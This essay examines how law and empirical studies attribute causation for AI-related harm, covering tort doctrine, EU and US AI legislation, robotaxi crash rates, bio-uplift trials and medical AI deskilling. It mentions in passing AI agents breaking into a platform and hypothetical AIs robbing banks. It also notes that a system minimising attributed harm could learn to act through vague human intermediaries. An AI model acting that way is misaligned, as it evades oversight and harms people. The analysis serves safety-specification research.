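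Five years later the same court heard a claim from the owners of two ships damaged in the same fire. This time the evidence suggested that the ship's engineer should have recognised a small risk, and the company lost. A rule that counts only foreseeable harm can lead to opposite rulings on the same fire, depending on the evidence about what was known beforehand.

Only the kind of harm has to be foreseeable, not its size. A careless driver who hits someone with an unusually thin skull is liable for the whole injury. By the same logic, a battery designer who expected small fires would be liable for a large one. Without this rule, a developer could exclude the worst outcomes from a limit on catastrophes by showing that it never imagined them.

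Many American courts use a related test, the scope of the risk. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts* limits liability to harms that result from the risks that made the conduct wrongful. In one of its illustrations, an adult hands a child a loaded gun. The adult is liable if the child shoots someone, but not if the child drops the gun on a toe, because the danger of dropping it wasn't what made the act careless.

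This test excludes butterfly effects. Nobody thinks a drive to the cinema is risky because it may change who dies on the roads decades later, so those deaths fall outside the scope of the risk. However, the test assumes that somebody has already identified what was wrong with the conduct. A bound that only limits deaths doesn't specify a particular danger. Whoever writes it would have to list the dangers it covers, such as overheating cells or toxic smoke, and the list will miss any they didn't think of.

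### The free act of another person

In *Causation in the Law*, first published in 1959, Hart and Honoré argued that courts and ordinary people treat some human acts as breaking the causal chain. Suppose someone throws a lighted cigarette into dry bracken. If a breeze fans the flames and the forest burns, the smoker caused the fire, although the breeze was just as necessary. But if the flames are dying and a second person deliberately pours petrol on them, the second person caused the fire.

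On this view, a later act breaks the chain if it is free, deliberate and informed. Acts by small children, or by people under threat, mistaken or in a panic, do not break it. Courts make an exception if the defendant's job was to guard against the later act. In an English case from 1948, a decorator left a client's house unlocked while he went out for wallpaper, and a thief walked in. The thief acted freely, but the decorator still had to pay for the stolen jewellery.

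The table applies foreseeability and the free-act test to the battery example.

| What happens after the AI system designs the battery | Is it foreseeable? | Is it a free, deliberate and informed act? |
|---|---|---|
| The operator believes a manual that wrongly calls inspections unnecessary | Yes | No, because the manual misled the operator |
| The operator knows the risk and skips inspections to save money | Yes, some operators will | Partly: the operator accepts the risk but does not want the fires |
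| An arsonist sets fire to a battery | Rarely | Yes |
| A second AI system advises the operator to stop inspecting | Probably | Unclear, because the test concerns human beings |

Both tests give a sensible answer for the misled operator. Here they improve on a path rule that excludes every route through a human decision, because that rule credited the AI system with preventing fires when the system's own manual was false.

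The tests differ most over weapons. If someone learns from an AI system how to make nerve gas and kills people with it, Hart and Honoré's principle makes the poisoner the cause of the deaths, because the poisoner acts freely, deliberately and with full knowledge. Yet developers foresee this kind of misuse and test for it. The principle works in criminal law because courts can punish the supplier separately, for instance for helping the poisoner. A physical outcome bound has no separate offence for the supplier, so it would have to include foreseeable crimes even when the criminal acts freely.

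### The European Union's draft guidance

The EU's AI Act requires providers of "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in recruitment or credit scoring, to report serious incidents to national authorities. A serious incident is one that leads "directly or indirectly" to death, to serious harm to health, property or the environment, or to certain other results. In September 2025 the European Commission published a draft explanation of these words, *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act*.

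Under the draft, an incident or malfunction is causal if the harm "in its concrete form" would not have occurred without it, or probably would not have. This is a but-for test, and the phrase "in its concrete form" is a useful qualification. In the earlier example, a drone bombs refugees just before rebels would have killed them, so there is no harm if we compare only who lives and who dies. The draft would count these deaths because deaths from a bomb differ in their concrete form from deaths at the hands of rebels. The drawback is that almost anything counts as a cause if the harm is described in enough detail, including whatever delayed an ambulance by a second.

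The draft explicitly includes harm that occurs through someone else's decision. In one example, an AI system misreads a medical image, leading a doctor to make a wrong diagnosis that harms the patient. In another, a system wrongly classifies a patient as low risk, and the doctor misses a condition that would otherwise have been easy to find. The doctor is misled in both cases, so Hart and Honoré would probably agree that the causal chain is unbroken.

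Indirect harm counts only if people used the system for its intended purpose or misused it in a reasonably foreseeable way, and if the incident was not due to "unexpected errors" by users. But users' errors are often quite predictable. A radiologist who has seen a system give 500 correct answers may not check the next one. It would be odd to call that unexpected, and a provider that did so would be excusing itself from responsibility for one of the main ways a medical AI system could hurt people.

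A provider probably can't make a use unexpected just by forbidding it. The law firm Paul Weiss, summarising separate draft guidelines on which systems are high-risk, reports that a blanket ban in the terms of service will not keep a system out of that category if the marketing or documentation makes the use feasible and reasonably foreseeable. Those guidelines deal with classification rather than causation, but it would be strange for the Commission to judge foreseeability differently in the two contexts.

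A less obvious limit is that the draft compares what happened with what would have happened without the *malfunction*, not without the AI system. A malfunction is a failure to perform as intended or as the technical documentation states, and the draft describes an incident as an unplanned deviation in performance. If the battery manual truthfully stated that fires would rise to 12 a year without inspections, the batteries would be performing as documented, and arguably none of the fires would be reportable. The OECD's definition, which the draft quotes in a footnote and is meant to stay close to, is broader because it also covers harm from the development or use of an AI system.

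The misread scan is also a slightly unfortunate example. According to the draft, the AI Act limits incident reports for AI systems that are medical devices to breaches of fundamental-rights law. Software that analyses scans for diagnosis will often be a medical device, so providers may report most such incidents under the EU's medical device rules instead.

The guidance still appears to be a draft. According to the European Commission's *AI Act* (2025) consultation notice, comments closed on 7 November 2025 and the reporting duty was due to apply from August 2026. An amending law published in July 2026 postponed the obligations for high-risk systems. Paul Weiss gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices and toys. The firm's summary does not cover incident reports separately,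 but since the reporting duty applies only to high-risk systems, it will probably have little practical effect before those dates.

Even then, this will be a duty to report, not to pay compensation. The draft accepts a likely causal link because a provider has at most 10 days to report after learning of a death, and 15 days for most other serious incidents. That standard is reasonable for an early warning but would be too loose for deciding whether a system had used up its permitted number of deaths.

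### "Materially contribute" in American law

American legislators chose different words in California's SB 53, signed in September 2025. The law requires developers of models trained with the most computing power to report critical safety incidents, and the largest of these developers to publish plans for managing catastrophic risk. It defines that risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will "materially contribute" to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human involvement, or evading the control of its developer or user.

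The "materially contribute" standard is probably easier to meet than the but-for test. British courts have used similar language since 1956, when a foundry worker with a lung disease won his case even though he had breathed in dust from two sources and his employer was at fault for only one. He did not have to prove that he would have stayed healthy without the dust from that source. This standard suits cases like the river with three polluting factories, where no single factory is a but-for cause of the fish deaths. But neither SB 53 nor its New York counterpart sets a numerical threshold for "materially", so it is unclear whether a model that saved a weapon maker three weeks out of two years would qualify.

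New York's RAISE Act reached the same wording by a longer route. The legislature passed a version in June 2025 that covered harm a developer had "caused or materially enabled". Gluck, in *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*, sets out a clause in that version on intervening human actors. Harm that such a person inflicted would count as the result of the developer's activities only if

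1. those activities were a substantial factor in bringing it about;
2. the person's conduct was reasonably foreseeable as a probable consequence of them; and
3. someone could reasonably have prevented or mitigated it.

The second condition, that the misuse be probable, could have excused developers in many cases. Developers can foresee that somebody may try to build a biological weapon with their model, but any particular attack is improbable, and perhaps so is any attack at all in a given year. The law is supposed to address rare catastrophes, so this condition fits it badly. The third condition is more defensible, since a developer can't do much about harm that nobody could have prevented.

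Governor Hochul signed the act in December 2025 with amendments that removed this clause. In an updated comparison, Gluck describes the two states' definitions of catastrophic risk as identical. The amended text is simpler and broader, but it leaves unclear how a regulator should treat a free human act between the model and the deaths. The help-with-weapons category strongly suggests that such an act does not end the developer's responsibility, because nearly every case in that category involves one.

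The practical stakes are lower than in a liability law. The June version would also have banned deploying models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the laws as signed mainly require developers to plan, disclose and report, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation in California and up to $3 million for repeat violations in New York. A developer therefore applies "materially contribute" mainly when deciding which risks to assess in advance. This is closer to how a physical outcome bound would be used than a lawsuit is, except that nobody has to calculate a probability.

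Both states exempt information that is publicly accessible from another source in a substantially similar form, which again applies the idea of marginal risk. A rival's chatbot might count as another source. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), the federal bill that would set national rules, partly closes this loophole by requiring a source "other than a foundation model".

The repair may be incomplete, because the bill's category for help with weapons covers only assistance that "is not publicly available" and lacks the same qualification. Once people can download a model that gives such help, a later developer could argue that the help is publicly available. The drafters presumably did not intend this, and a few words would fix it.

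The bill also defines mitigation as acceptable if it makes a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of both. Like any limit on net harm, this allows a larger risk of mass death from a model that promises more good.

### Where the FRONTIER Act stands

Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) on 23 July 2026 with five original co-sponsors from both parties (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). The bill takes up part of a broader proposal, the Great American AI Act (Baeza Garcia, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, 2026). In August, Representative Suhas Subramanyam was pressing for a committee to consider the bill in September and wanted to add rules on containing models, after OpenAI's agents broke into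 the AI platform Hugging Face (Kelley, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, 2026).

The bill does not seem to have got much further. In *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, Saxena (2026) found in mid-September that none of the eleven had reached the House floor. In *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report that attempts to pass binding safeguards then stalled in Congress and that Republican senators blocked efforts to fast-track two AI safety bills.

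Democrats won both chambers in November, and the incoming majority's plans for AI are still unclear, as Lau and colleagues wrote in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. Any bill that hasn't passed when the new Congress begins in January lapses, so supporters of the FRONTIER Act will probably have to reintroduce it. They could improve the definition when they do.

### Splitting the fault for a fatal crash

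*Benavides v. Tesla* shows how one jury treated a crash that involved both a machine and a careless person. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S through Key Largo, Florida, with its Autopilot driver-assistance system on. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it with his foot on the accelerator. The car went through a junction and struck a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, aged 22, and seriously injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

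Tesla argued that the driver alone caused the crash, since pressing the accelerator overrode the car's control of its speed. The plaintiffs argued that Tesla had encouraged drivers to trust Autopilot too much and had let it operate on roads it wasn't designed for. In August 2025 a federal jury assigned 67% of the fault to the driver and 33% to Tesla. It set compensation at about $129 million, with Tesla's share about $43 million, and ordered Tesla to pay another $200 million in punitive damages. The trial judge refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026. Tesla had said it would appeal.

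McGee's mistake did not break the causal chain. He was careless but didn't mean to hit anyone, so his act was not deliberate in Hart and Honoré's sense. The plaintiffs' case also depended on the claim that the design and marketing of Autopilot had made him less attentive. A path rule that ignored effects that pass through human decisions would have excluded that claim.

The percentages are meant for dividing damages, and they would be a poor way to count deaths. If a regulator allowed a carmaker 100 attributable deaths a year and counted a third of each death like this one, about 300 people could die before the company reached its limit. A better limit would count the whole death if a safer design would have prevented it, whatever the driver's share of the blame.

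### Suits over suicides after chatbot use

The harder cases concern people who killed themselves after long conversations with a chatbot. Courts traditionally treated suicide as a free act that broke the chain of causation, with exceptions for people whom the defendant had a duty to protect or whose state of mind the defendant had caused. Families suing AI companies have to show that exceptions like these apply, or persuade a court that the death was a foreseeable result of how the company designed its product.

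Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old from Florida, died in February 2024 after months of intense conversations with characters on Character.AI. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google. In May 2025 a federal judge allowed most of her claims to proceed. The judge was willing to treat the app as a product for claims about defects in its design, but not for claims about the ideas its characters expressed. In January 2026 the companies agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families, so no jury decided whether the chatbot had caused his death.

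The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California who died in April 2025, sued OpenAI that August, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged his suicidal thoughts over several months. In its November reply, OpenAI denied causing his death and blamed misuse of the product that it said it could not have foreseen. It also said ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. Seven more suits against OpenAI followed that month, several over other deaths.

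OpenAI's defence is close to the exclusion for unexpected use in the EU's draft. It isn't obviously a good defence for a general-purpose chatbot, because people in distress predictably confide in anything that answers. The design-defect argument seems more promising for a safety rule, since a regulator doesn't have to prove what went on in one person's mind to check whether a chatbot tends to discourage people from seeking help. But that rule would cover only outputs. A bound on deaths would still need an estimate of how many users would have died without the chatbot, which a lawsuit about one teenager can't provide.

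### Five experiments on who caused a bank theft

Judges often tell jurors to use common sense about causation, so it matters how ordinary people judge cases that involve AI. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) reports five online experiments with British and American participants. Each participant read a short story in which someone hacks hundreds of accounts at a fictional bank and millions of dollars disappear. Participants then rated everyone involved from 0 to 100 on how much they caused the outcome, how much they were to blame and how well they could have foreseen it. They also estimated how likely the theft would have been without each one's contribution.

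In the first experiment, 50 participants judged a scenario in which a user asks an AI system to "generate money quickly" and the system decides by itself to rob the bank. They gave the AI an average causality score of 80 and the user 42. The blame scores were close to these, at 78 for the AI and 45 for the user.

The second experiment varied how much the AI decides. About 160 people each read one of three versions. In the low-autonomy version, the user tells the AI to break into accounts at the bank. The medium-autonomy version repeats the vague request for money. In the high-autonomy version, the user only mentions his hopes for a political campaign, and the AI concludes that money would increase its own influence and tries to get it.

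| AI autonomy | Causality: AI | Causality: user | Blame: AI | Blame: user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 62 | 82 | 47 | 87 |
| Medium | 80 | 51 | 74 | 50 |
| High | 78 | 48 | 73 | 49 |

Participants shift responsibility from the user to the AI once the AI chooses the method, and their ratings hardly change when it also chooses the goal. Carro and Lagnado plausibly see this as an effect of autonomy, but the stories differ in other ways. In the low-autonomy story, the user intends the theft and is described as "a malicious user", so some of his extra 30 points may reflect his malice. In the high-autonomy story, a man who has only talked about his political plans still receives 49 out of 100 for blame. This is puzzling, and suggests that participants give middling scores to anyone the researchers ask about.

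These ratings do not follow the but-for test. In the low-autonomy version, participants thought the theft about equally unlikely without the user (24 out of 100) and without the AI (22). Yet they rated the user 20 points higher than the AI for causality and almost 40 points higher for blame.

### Swapping the roles

In the third experiment, with 160 participants, the AI gives the instruction and the human does the hacking. The table compares the causality scores with those for the original roles, all rounded to whole numbers.

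| Story | Score of whoever gives the instruction | Score of whoever does the hacking |
|---|---|---|
| Human tells AI to hack the bank | 82 | 62 |
| AI tells human to hack the bank | 56 | 84 |
| Human asks AI for money, and AI decides to hack | 51 | 80 |
| AI tells human to make money, and human decides to hack | 27 | 93 |

For the same act, the human always scores 13 to 26 points higher than the AI. When one orders the hacking and the other carries it out, the human comes out as the main cause in either role. When the instruction is vague, whoever decides to hack is the main cause, and a human who makes that decision gets nearly all the responsibility.

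The comparison between original and swapped roles is weaker evidence than a single experiment would have been, because Carro and Lagnado recruited the two groups separately, with average ages of about 38 and 45. The differences in results are large enough that age alone seems unlikely to explain them. A human taking orders from a chatbot to rob a bank is also a stranger story than the reverse, and participants may have felt that anyone who obeyed must have wanted to do it anyway.

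### Naming the developer and dividing the AI

The fourth experiment added the company that built the AI. In one version, the company's tests had shown that the system could attack banks, but it released the system anyway to get ahead of competitors. In the other, the company had skipped the tests. Participants gave the company a similar causality rating in both versions, about 80, although it was much further from the theft than the AI was.

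Naming the developer lowered the user's scores, especially after the vague request, but left the AI's mostly unchanged. Participants were quite willing to hold a company responsible for an AI system's decision, so they showed no sign of the "responsibility gap" that worries some philosophers, in which nobody answers for what an autonomous machine does. But they knew from the story exactly what the company had done wrong. The experiment did not include a company that had run every reasonable test, which participants might have judged less harshly.

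In the fifth experiment, the AI consisted of a language model that planned the theft and a separate tool that carried it out. After a vague request, the tool scored 78 for causality, the language model 69 and the user 25. The user had scored 51 when the story described a single AI system. He did the same thing in both stories, so the more detailed description of the software roughly halved his score.

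### Nearness and intention

Earlier studies mostly found that people give more weight to causes near the end of a chain. In a 2024 experiment by Cheung and colleagues, where one human put another up to a harmful act, participants usually named the person who carried it out as the cause. But Reuter and colleagues found in 2014, as Carro and Lagnado recount, that the effect of nearness almost disappears if the earlier person broke a norm and the later one didn't. Lagnado and Channon showed in 2008 that people rate intended and foreseeable acts as more causal than unintended acts or physical events.

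The new results fit this account fairly well if people see an obedient AI as something like a physical event. The AI that follows an order to hack is nearest to the theft, but participants trace the theft to the person who gave the order, much as Hart and Honoré's observer traces the fire to the smoker rather than the breeze. When the AI chooses the method itself, participants treat it more like a person whose choice breaks the causal chain. Between the two parts of the AI system, which are alike in kind, nearness matters again, and the tool that moves the money scores higher.

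Researchers have not settled whether people generally blame machines more or less than humans. Studies of automated vehicles have found more blame for the system than for the human, while a study set on a farm found less blame for a robot than for a person or company that made the same decision. Carro and Lagnado's experiments all use one crime, and their participants read about stolen money, not deaths. The driver in *Benavides* had his foot on the accelerator, so the 67% that the jury assigned to him may not reflect the same preference for human culprits.

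### Human labels in a safety specification

Nobody has a formal definition of causing harm, so a developer might rely on human judgements instead. Raters would read descriptions of what an AI system did and what happened next, and label the cases in which the AI caused harm. A model trained on these labels would serve as the specification. The bank experiments give a fair idea of what it would contain.

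Suppose harm counted against an AI whenever its average causality score was above 50. An AI that received a vague request and robbed a bank would score 80, so the theft would count. If the AI instead told a person to make money fast and that person robbed the bank, the AI would score 27 and the theft would not count. A system built to keep its attributed harm low would learn to act through people and keep its instructions vague. Any rule that leaves out human reactions creates the same loophole, but here it would be harder to find because nobody would have written the exclusion down.

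Using shares instead of scores would again make the result depend on what counts as one system. With one AI system and one user, the AI's 80 points are 61% of the total. If the AI is described as two parts, the language model has 40%, the tool 46% and the user 15% (rounded). If the rule counted harm only against a system with more than half the responsibility, the developer could escape it by presenting its product as two products, even though the two parts together would have a larger share than before. The EU's draft guidelines on high-risk systems avoid a similar trick by assessing an AI agent as a whole.

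Raters also disagree a great deal. In the first experiment, the standard deviation of the user's causality score was 33 points. With five raters per case, an average would typically be off by about 15 points, which is enough to move many cases across a threshold. More raters would reduce this noise but would not remove the preference for human culprits.

Raters can reasonably label some parts of the specification, such as whether an injury is serious or whether an operator was entitled to rely on a manual. They are less reliable on what would have happened otherwise, which a world model can at least calculate from stated assumptions. A developer that collects labels on causation could test them by showing raters the same events with the roles swapped or the software divided, and discard any labelling rule that gives different answers when the physical facts are the same. Written instructions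 might also help. Jurors get a legal definition of causation and hear evidence from both sides, whereas Carro and Lagnado's participants read a few paragraphs and answered with a slider.

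## Measuring how much physical harm an AI system adds

Researchers can sometimes measure what would have happened without an AI system by comparing people who use it with similar people who don't, whereas people who judge a case from a written description can only guess. Most of the evidence comes from laboratory trials, driverless cars and medicine.

### Novices in a laboratory

A language model might add to the risk of a biological attack by helping untrained people do laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested how much models help with such work. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience worked alone for eight weeks on five tasks modelled on steps in making a virus. Of these, 76 people, chosen at random, could use the internet but no language models. The other 77 could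 also use the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally screen for dangerous requests. The staff who assessed the work did not know which group it came from.

The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with language models did (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 with the internet alone (6.6%), and the trial found no significant difference. The group with language models did better on four of the five tasks. The gap was clearest in growing cells, where 69% succeeded, compared with 55% of the internet-only group. People with language models also tended to get further before they got stuck.

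After seeing these results, Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that access to language models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. The models may therefore have slightly reduced the chance of success or more than doubled it. The trial was too small to give a more precise estimate, because Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%. At the lower rates they found, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

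*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) found a much larger effect in computer-based work. Novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet, and they outscored experts on three of the four problem sets that had expert scores.

Some of the gap between the two studies probably comes from the skills needed for laboratory work, such as keeping samples sterile and recognising unhealthy cells. Both groups in the laboratory trial rated YouTube more helpful than any single language model. But 40% of the people with language models never uploaded an image, so more practised users might have benefited more from the models.

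### Why task success is not a probability of harm

The laboratory trial measures marginal risk, since it compares language models with the internet alone. Its result also depends on the participants, who chose which advice to follow and could fail by misunderstanding a good answer.

However, the researchers gave everyone a goal, a stocked laboratory and hourly pay. A real attacker would have to want to do harm, obtain the materials, combine the separate steps and avoid getting caught. A language model could affect any of these. If it made an attack look easier, for example, more people might try, and a trial that assigns the task to everyone can't detect that. The trial also lasted only eight weeks, while a determined person might spend years.

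Even a precise result would give only a ratio. If p is the probability of a catastrophe without the model, and the model multiplies it by R, then the model adds

p(R − 1)

Suppose R is 1.4 for a whole attack, which is a generous reading of a result about single tasks. If p is 1 in 10,000 over ten years, the model adds 40 in a million, far above a limit of one in a million. If p is one in a million, the model adds 0.4 in a million and stays within the limit. The trial contains no information about p, and nobody knows it to within a factor of 100.

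Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as an estimate of the worst-case risk from frontier models. The models they tested are well over a year old, and current ones are much more capable.

### Driverless cars and human drivers

Driverless cars provide far more data than a laboratory trial, but nobody assigns them to journeys at random, so researchers compare a fleet's crashes per mile with those of human drivers in the same places. Most of this work concerns Waymo because other companies publish little or nothing about their mileage.

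The peer-reviewed *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) used Waymo's own data on 56.7 million miles and found that the largest reduction was in crashes between vehicles at intersections. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger), an independent preprint from July 2026, compared about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024 with 222 billion human miles in the same urban areas, excluding motorways. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety supported the study.

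The main difficulty was deciding what to count. Companies had to report almost any contact to the federal government, but human drivers rarely call the police about a scratched bumper. So Teoh and colleagues read every account, judged whether a reasonable person would have reported the crash to the police, and included the cases where the answer was "maybe". The table gives crashes per million miles. The first and last Waymo figures are calculated from Teoh and colleagues' counts.

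| Waymo crashes counted | Waymo | Human drivers, police-reported |
|---|---|---|
| Every driverless crash in the federal files | 7.4 | 4.06 |
| Crashes a reasonable person might report | 1.28 | 4.06 |
| Reportable crashes with a known injury | 0.28 | 1.49 |
| Reportable crashes to which the Waymo car was, or may have been, the main contributor | 0.20 | No figure |

In the second row, Waymo's rate is 68% lower than that of human drivers. If Teoh and colleagues had included every scrape, it would have looked 83% higher. The partly subjective judgement about what to count therefore affects the result more than any plausible change in how the cars drive.

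The choice of human benchmark matters too. Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco. It was 3% higher in Austin, though that figure comes from two Waymo crashes. Waymo puts the human rate of serious-injury crashes at 0.10 per million miles in Phoenix and 0.39 in San Francisco. A fleet that moved from Phoenix to San Francisco could therefore have serious crashes more often than before but still less often than local drivers.

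Averages for human drivers include drunk and distracted people, so careful drivers would be harder for an AI system to outperform. Limiting the comparison to drivers of newer cars makes less difference. According to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims over 25.3 million miles than drivers in general, and 90% fewer than drivers of the latest vehicles.

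Some of the reduction in injuries comes from cars being empty rather than from better driving. In 31 of Waymo's 64 reportable crashes, nobody was in the Waymo car, so there were fewer people to hurt. A bound on injuries should include this as a real reduction, although Teoh and colleagues point out that robotaxis could cancel it out by adding to traffic.

At the human rate, the same 50 million miles would have produced about 203 crashes, so the net effect is about 139 fewer crashes. Gross harm is harder to estimate because no crash database can show which of the people in the 64 crashes would have crashed anyway.

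### All crashes or only those at fault

Teoh and colleagues thought that the Waymo car was the main contributor to five of the 64 crashes, and possibly to another five. Counting only those ten gives the rate of 0.20 in the table, but it would be unfair to compare that with the rate for all human crashes. If human drivers were the main contributors to half of their crashes, Waymo's rate would be about 90% lower than theirs, which is close to the reduction in liability claims.

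For a limit on deaths or injuries, counting all crashes and comparing them with a human benchmark is safer than counting only at-fault crashes, because under fault rules such as Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a system can be cleared of blame for crashes it could have avoided.

The assessment of fault also depends on who describes the crash. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, used a language model to classify the accounts that operators of automated cars had filed with the federal government. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact showed that the automated car had struck the other vehicle. The language model classified only seven of them that way, even though Jang had instructed it to use only the points of contact. Jang thinks the operators' framing influenced the classification. A regulator that used such accounts to assign fault would have the same problem.

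Jang used the recorded contact points to study rear-end crashes above a set level of severity. Automated cars hit the vehicle ahead about 12 times for every 100 times they were hit from behind, whereas for human drivers the two numbers are equal. Automated cars could have a low ratio because they rarely hit the vehicle ahead, or because they brake abruptly and cause other drivers to hit them. The evidence so far is mildly reassuring, since Teoh and colleagues found that other drivers rear-ended Waymo cars 40% less often per mile than they rear-ended human-driven cars, although the statistical uncertainty just about allows for no difference.

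People may also change their behavior around automated cars in ways that don't appear in a fleet's record. A pedestrian used to cars that always yield might step out in front of a car that doesn't yield. Measuring this would require comparing crash rates for all traffic in areas with and without robotaxis, preferably as the service reached different areas at different times.

### The 30-second reporting rule

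The *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), from the American road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), has been in force since June 2025. Under it, companies must report certain crashes if the automated system was engaged at any time from 30 seconds before the crash began until it ended. Even a failed attempt to engage the system during that period counts. Another vehicle's crash can count even if the automated car touched nothing, as long as the car's steering, braking or other behaviour contributed to the crash or somebody alleges that it did.

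The 30-second window stops a company from leaving out a crash on the grounds that the system handed control to a human just before impact. In a May 2026 notice, *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget*, NHTSA decided to keep the rule unchanged, explaining that 30 seconds allows for the time a handover takes and for drivers' confusion about whether they or the car are in control. The agency also plans to make the order a permanent regulation.

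This is a sensible rule for finding defects, but the number of reports doesn't measure how many crashes automated driving adds. The order has no baseline and doesn't require companies to report mileage. NHTSA says in the notice that the programme is an early warning, not designed for "apples-to-apples" comparisons. The 2025 amendment also dropped many minor crashes in which another vehicle hits the automated car, so a fall in reports after June 2025 wouldn't by itself mean the cars had become safer.

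A short window also misses slow effects on people. Suppose a driver uses automation every day for a year, gets out of practice and then crashes while driving manually. The system may have contributed to that crash even though it wasn't engaged in the 30 seconds before it.

### Doctors who get right and wrong advice

Medical AI often affects patients through a doctor who can accept or reject its advice, so testing the system alone can be misleading about its effect. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a randomised trial from 2024 in which 50 doctors worked through written cases. Those with access to a language model had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for those using only conventional resources, a difference that was not statistically significant. The language model on its own scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without access.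 The doctors with access apparently ignored or failed to draw out much of the useful information it could have provided.

Other studies deliberately include bad advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* summarises a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which correct AI advice made accurate decisions much more likely, but wrong advice lowered accuracy below what people achieved without AI. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* reports that doctors' answers often stayed the same or got worse after biased output from a language model, and that showing the doctors the model's reasoning didn't help.

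Estimating harm from such results also requires knowing how often the system is wrong in practice. Suppose doctors diagnose 70% of patients correctly on their own, 90% with correct advice and 50% with wrong advice. If the advice is correct for 90 patients out of 100, doctors make 18 fewer mistakes with those patients and 2 more with the other 10. The net effect is 16 fewer mistakes, while a gross count of harm includes at least the 2 extra ones. But in a trial that gave wrong advice half the time, the same doctors would diagnose 70% of patients correctly, and the system would seem to make no difference.

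These trials also tend to have very short time windows. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes that most randomised studies have used fixed written cases or structured tasks, not live consultations. A doctor's mistake on a written case harms no one, and a colleague or a later test might catch a real mistake.

### Doctors after the AI is switched off

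AI can also affect patients whom it never examines. During a colonoscopy, a doctor looks inside the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems can highlight possible growths on the screen. In a 2025 study, Budzyń and colleagues examined how well doctors found adenomas without this help after they had become used to it.

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. The study compared colonoscopies performed without AI in the three months before the centres introduced an AI system and in the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 procedures before and in 22.4% of 648 procedures after. If the AI caused the whole drop, about 39 patients in the second group had an adenoma that the doctors would previously have found.

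The before-and-after design can't establish that AI caused the drop in adenoma detection. *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that nobody randomised the procedures, and that seasonal variation, other trends over time or a change in the mix of patients could explain the drop. For example, if doctors saved the AI for patients who seemed more likely to have adenomas, the patients examined without it would have had fewer to find. A comparison group of similar centres that didn't introduce AI would have helped account for seasonal variation and other shared trends. The study also measured detection, not cancer, which might take years to appear.

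Researchers have begun to use stronger designs. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) ran a prospective trial, which lets researchers plan the measurements before doctors start using the system, in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*. The effect may also differ for beginners. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) report in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* that training with AI improved the quality of trainees' later colonoscopies, although the study included only six doctors.

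If the loss of skill is real, the choice of baseline matters a great deal. Suppose doctors find adenomas in 32% of patients with the AI on (an invented figure) and in 22.4% with it off. Compared with the original 28.4%, the AI raises detection by 3.6 percentage points when it is on and lowers it by 6 points when it is off. Doctors would have to use it in more than 62.5% of procedures for patients as a whole to benefit.

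The stepwise inaction baseline produces a very different result because it compares the AI's next output with switching the AI off today. By that measure, the system adds 9.6 points every time doctors use it. The more skill the doctors had lost, the more useful the system would appear, and the patients examined without AI would not count. Including those patients requires a comparison with doctors who never had the system.

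### Catastrophes too rare to count

Comparisons like these work only when the outcome happens often enough to compare rates. Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes in Waymo's 50 million driverless miles. Human drivers had about 0.022 fatal crash involvements per million miles, so they would be expected to have about 1.1 over the same distance. A fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have had about a one-in-three chance of no fatal crashes, so their absence is weak evidence of safety.

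If an event never happens in n trials, the data can rule out only rates above about 3/n with 95% confidence. After 50 million miles without a fatal crash, the rate could still be as high as 0.06 fatal crashes per million miles, almost three times the human rate. To show this way that it was safer than human drivers, a fleet would need to drive about 136 million miles without a fatal crash. Waymo had driven 170.7 million miles without a human driver by December 2025, so mileage is no longer the main obstacle to comparing ordinary road deaths.

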